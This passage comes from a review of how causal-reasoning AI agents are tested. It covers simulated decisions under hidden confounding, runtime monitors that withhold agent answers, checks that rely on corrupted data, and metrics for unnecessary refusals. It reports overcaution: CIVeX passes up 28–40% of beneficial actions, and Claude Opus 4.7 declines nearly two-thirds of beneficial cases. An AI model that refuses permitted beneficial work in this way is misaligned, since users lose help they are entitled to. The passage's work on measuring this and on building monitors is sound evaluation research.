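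Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated decisions about computer operations, just over half of them beneficial. In the adversarial cases, a hidden confounder made harmful actions look helpful and helpful ones look harmful. The table shows the share of all decisions that led to harmful actions as the confounder grew stronger.

| Strength of the hidden confounder | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
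|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that trusts the raw association | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 44.1% | 45.6% |
| CIVeX | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the highest confounding strength, the simple rule approved nearly every harmful action. CIVeX's results stayed the same across strengths because its graph already included the hidden confounder, so it set the misleading data aside each time. Where an experiment was possible, it also received a second dataset in which the simulator had assigned the action at random.

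Those experiments account for the whole gain in the adversarial cases. CIVeX scored 2.23 there, compared with 2.76 for perfect decisions. Without experiments it scored 0.99, the same as a program that always abstained. With weaker confounding, checking the existing data raised the score from 1.43 to 2.04, and experiments added another 0.25. The simple rule made no mistakes in those cases and scored 2.90, so CIVeX's caution lowered its score.

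Language models did worse than the program at the same job. When Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same graph and a statistical summary and told to reason step by step, it took no harmful actions in the adversarial cases but turned down nearly two-thirds of the beneficial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned down fewer, but 1% of its decisions were harmful actions.

Rovai tested CIVeX on only the safer kind of graph error, relabelling recorded confounders as hidden. This made CIVeX more cautious. Harmful actions stayed at zero, and correct actions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of decisions. The more dangerous error is leaving a real hidden confounder out of the graph. CIVeX's guarantee of taking a harmful action at most 5% of the time assumes a correct graph, so a tester should delete the confounder from the graph and count the harmful actions.

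### Monitoring agents while they run

A monitor watches the exchange between agents and steps in before they finish. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two small, older models answer multiple-choice questions separately. Each model then read the other's reasoning and answered again, and a third model, Llama 3.2, gave a final verdict. The questions covered computing subjects and did not involve causal analysis.

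| Subject (questions) | Phi-3, before and after | Gemma 2, before and after | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (58) | 60.3% → 93.1% | 87.9% → 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Machine learning (110) | 94.5% → 98.2% | 95.5% → 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Networking (98) | 83.7% → 91.8% | 90.8% → 89.8% | 88.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the weaker model, Phi-3, which corrected 37 wrong answers and changed 6 right answers to wrong ones. Gemma 2 corrected 14 and made 10 wrong. The final verdict was right on only five more of the 266 questions than Gemma 2 alone, and it was worse on networking. Sakib and Das also propose treating a large difference between the two models' reasoning as a warning sign, but they report results only for the revised answers and don't show whether the difference predicts errors. They report no running costs. The procedure takes five model calls per question, so a fair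 baseline would be a vote among five separate answers.

Monitors that call no model can add almost no run time. The one in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent. It withholds an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool results. Of the answers withheld under the first rule, 85% would have been wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. The second rule did worse than chance, at 24%, partly because it counted list numbers and pieces of dates as invented figures. In another set of runs, 100 of the 186 answers the monitor withheld would have been wrong, compared with about 130 if it had withheld 186 at random.

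A tester should always compare a monitor with random withholding. Speed matters too, since Xie and colleagues note that their message-checking defence slows a system down when it runs live. More elaborate monitoring may add little. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), tracking risk over several steps improved the ranking of risky outputs by 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did so only in systems whose agents work in sequence.

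In causal analysis, the rule about invented numbers would block a made-up effect of +25 but allow an estimate of −14, which the software does return if nobody adjusts for severity.

### When the check uses the same bad data

The main objection to all these remedies is that a check can't correct a claim if both rely on the same corrupted data. Suppose the hospital's table has no severity column:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
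|---|---|---|
| Treated | 290 | 210 |
| Untreated | 360 | 140 |

The original hospital, where treatment raises recovery by 10 points, produces this table, but so would a hospital where all patients were equally ill and treatment lowered recovery by 14 points. Because their records are identical, any method that uses only the records must give the same answer for both. Reanalyzing the records therefore cannot establish the +10 effect, however many agents or algorithms are used.

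The 95% interval around the raw effect doesn't reveal the error either. It runs from about −20 to −8 points, which looks decisive but excludes the true effect. Checking the causal graph might not help, because CauTion could correctly draw an arrow from treatment to recovery and an analyst who relied on that two-variable graph would still report −14 points.

Corrupted data can also cause a check to penalise a correct agent. CauTion scores models against the verdicts on which the three algorithms agree, so if noise leads all three to miss the same arrow, a model that correctly reports the arrow loses credit. The same risk applies to checks based on text. The program that Vaidya and colleagues use to select causal answers can build the causal structure it needs from the question's text, so if that text contains the false note about randomisation, the program may approve the answer that the note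 suggests.

A tester can find out how much a check depends on shared data by corrupting the agents' data, the check's data, both or neither. A check that works only when its own data are clean is still useful, but its owner needs to know about that limit. The case where both are corrupted matters most, because in a hospital with only one database, the agents and the check use the same data.

### Four answers to the objection

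Suppose staff look up severity in a second data source, the paper charts of 200 randomly chosen patients. The adjusted effect would average +10, with a 95% interval of about −4 to +24. Excluding zero from the interval would take around 420 charts. The charts help only if staff recorded severity in them independently, because values copied from a faulty database would repeat the fault.

An experiment that assigns treatment at random breaks the link between treatment and severity, even if no one records severity. With recovery rates of 70% and 60%, a trial would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CIVeX's simulated experiments were unbiased and available at once, but a hospital would need time, money and ethical approval to run a real trial. An agent can therefore recommend a trial but can't count on having one.

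Even without further assumptions, the table puts bounds on the treatment's effect. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 recovered with treatment. If the 500 untreated patients had been treated, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate if everyone were treated lies between 29% and 79%. The same reasoning gives 36% to 86% if no one were treated. The effect is therefore between 29 − 86 = −57 and 79 − 36 = +43 percentage points. This range includes +10, but it is too wide to guide a doctor and doesn't show whether treatment helps or harms.

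A sensitivity analysis asks a narrower question, namely how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose some unrecorded factor lowers recovery by 40 points, with or without treatment. If it is more common among treated patients by a share d, then:

true effect = −14 + 40 × d

The apparent harm disappears at d = 0.35. In the original data, 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones were severe, so d is 0.6 and the formula gives −14 + 24 = +10. d can't be calculated from the table, but an agent could report the 0.35 threshold and ask a doctor, who can judge whether it is plausible if they know that the clinic treats mostly severe cases.

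If none of these is available, the system should decline to answer and explain what is missing. For example, if it reports that the effect can't be estimated because severity was not recorded, the hospital knows what to collect next. An agent can say this only if it knows or suspects that severity matters, which the table doesn't show. A language model's background knowledge may be more useful for recognizing such missing variables than for calculating the effect.

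### Measuring unnecessary refusals

Once a system can refuse, testers need its rates of both missed and false abstention, as in CausalDS. The simplest design uses matched pairs of problems, such as the patient records with and without severity. The following figures are hypothetical:

| System | With severity (100): right, wrong, declined | Without severity (100): answered, declined |
|---|---|---|
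| Always answers | 90, 10, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Selective | 80, 4, 16 | 15, 85 |
| Always declines | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 100 |

The selective system's false abstention rate is 16%, and it gives a number in 15% of the cases where the data can't support one. Overall accuracy would not show these two rates, and which system is best depends on how heavily each mistake is penalized. If the penalty is 1 for an unsupported or wrong answer and w for an unnecessary refusal, the selective system's total penalty is 19 + 16w, and that of the system that always declines is 100w. Always declining has the lower penalty if w is below about 0.23. The tester should therefore set the penalties before seeing the results, or report the ranking for several values of w, as Rovai does.

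Rovai reports that CIVeX took no harmful actions in the main tests but passed up 40% of the beneficial ones under moderate confounding and 28% under adversarial confounding. The number of harmful actions alone does not show how many beneficial actions it missed.

If a system has an adjustable threshold, a tester can vary it and plot the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered. The tester can then compare a group of agents with a single agent when both answer the same share of questions. If the group makes fewer errors only because it answers fewer questions, the extra agents have made it more cautious but not more accurate. As in CausalT5k, a refusal should earn credit only if it names the missing information, which here is severity.
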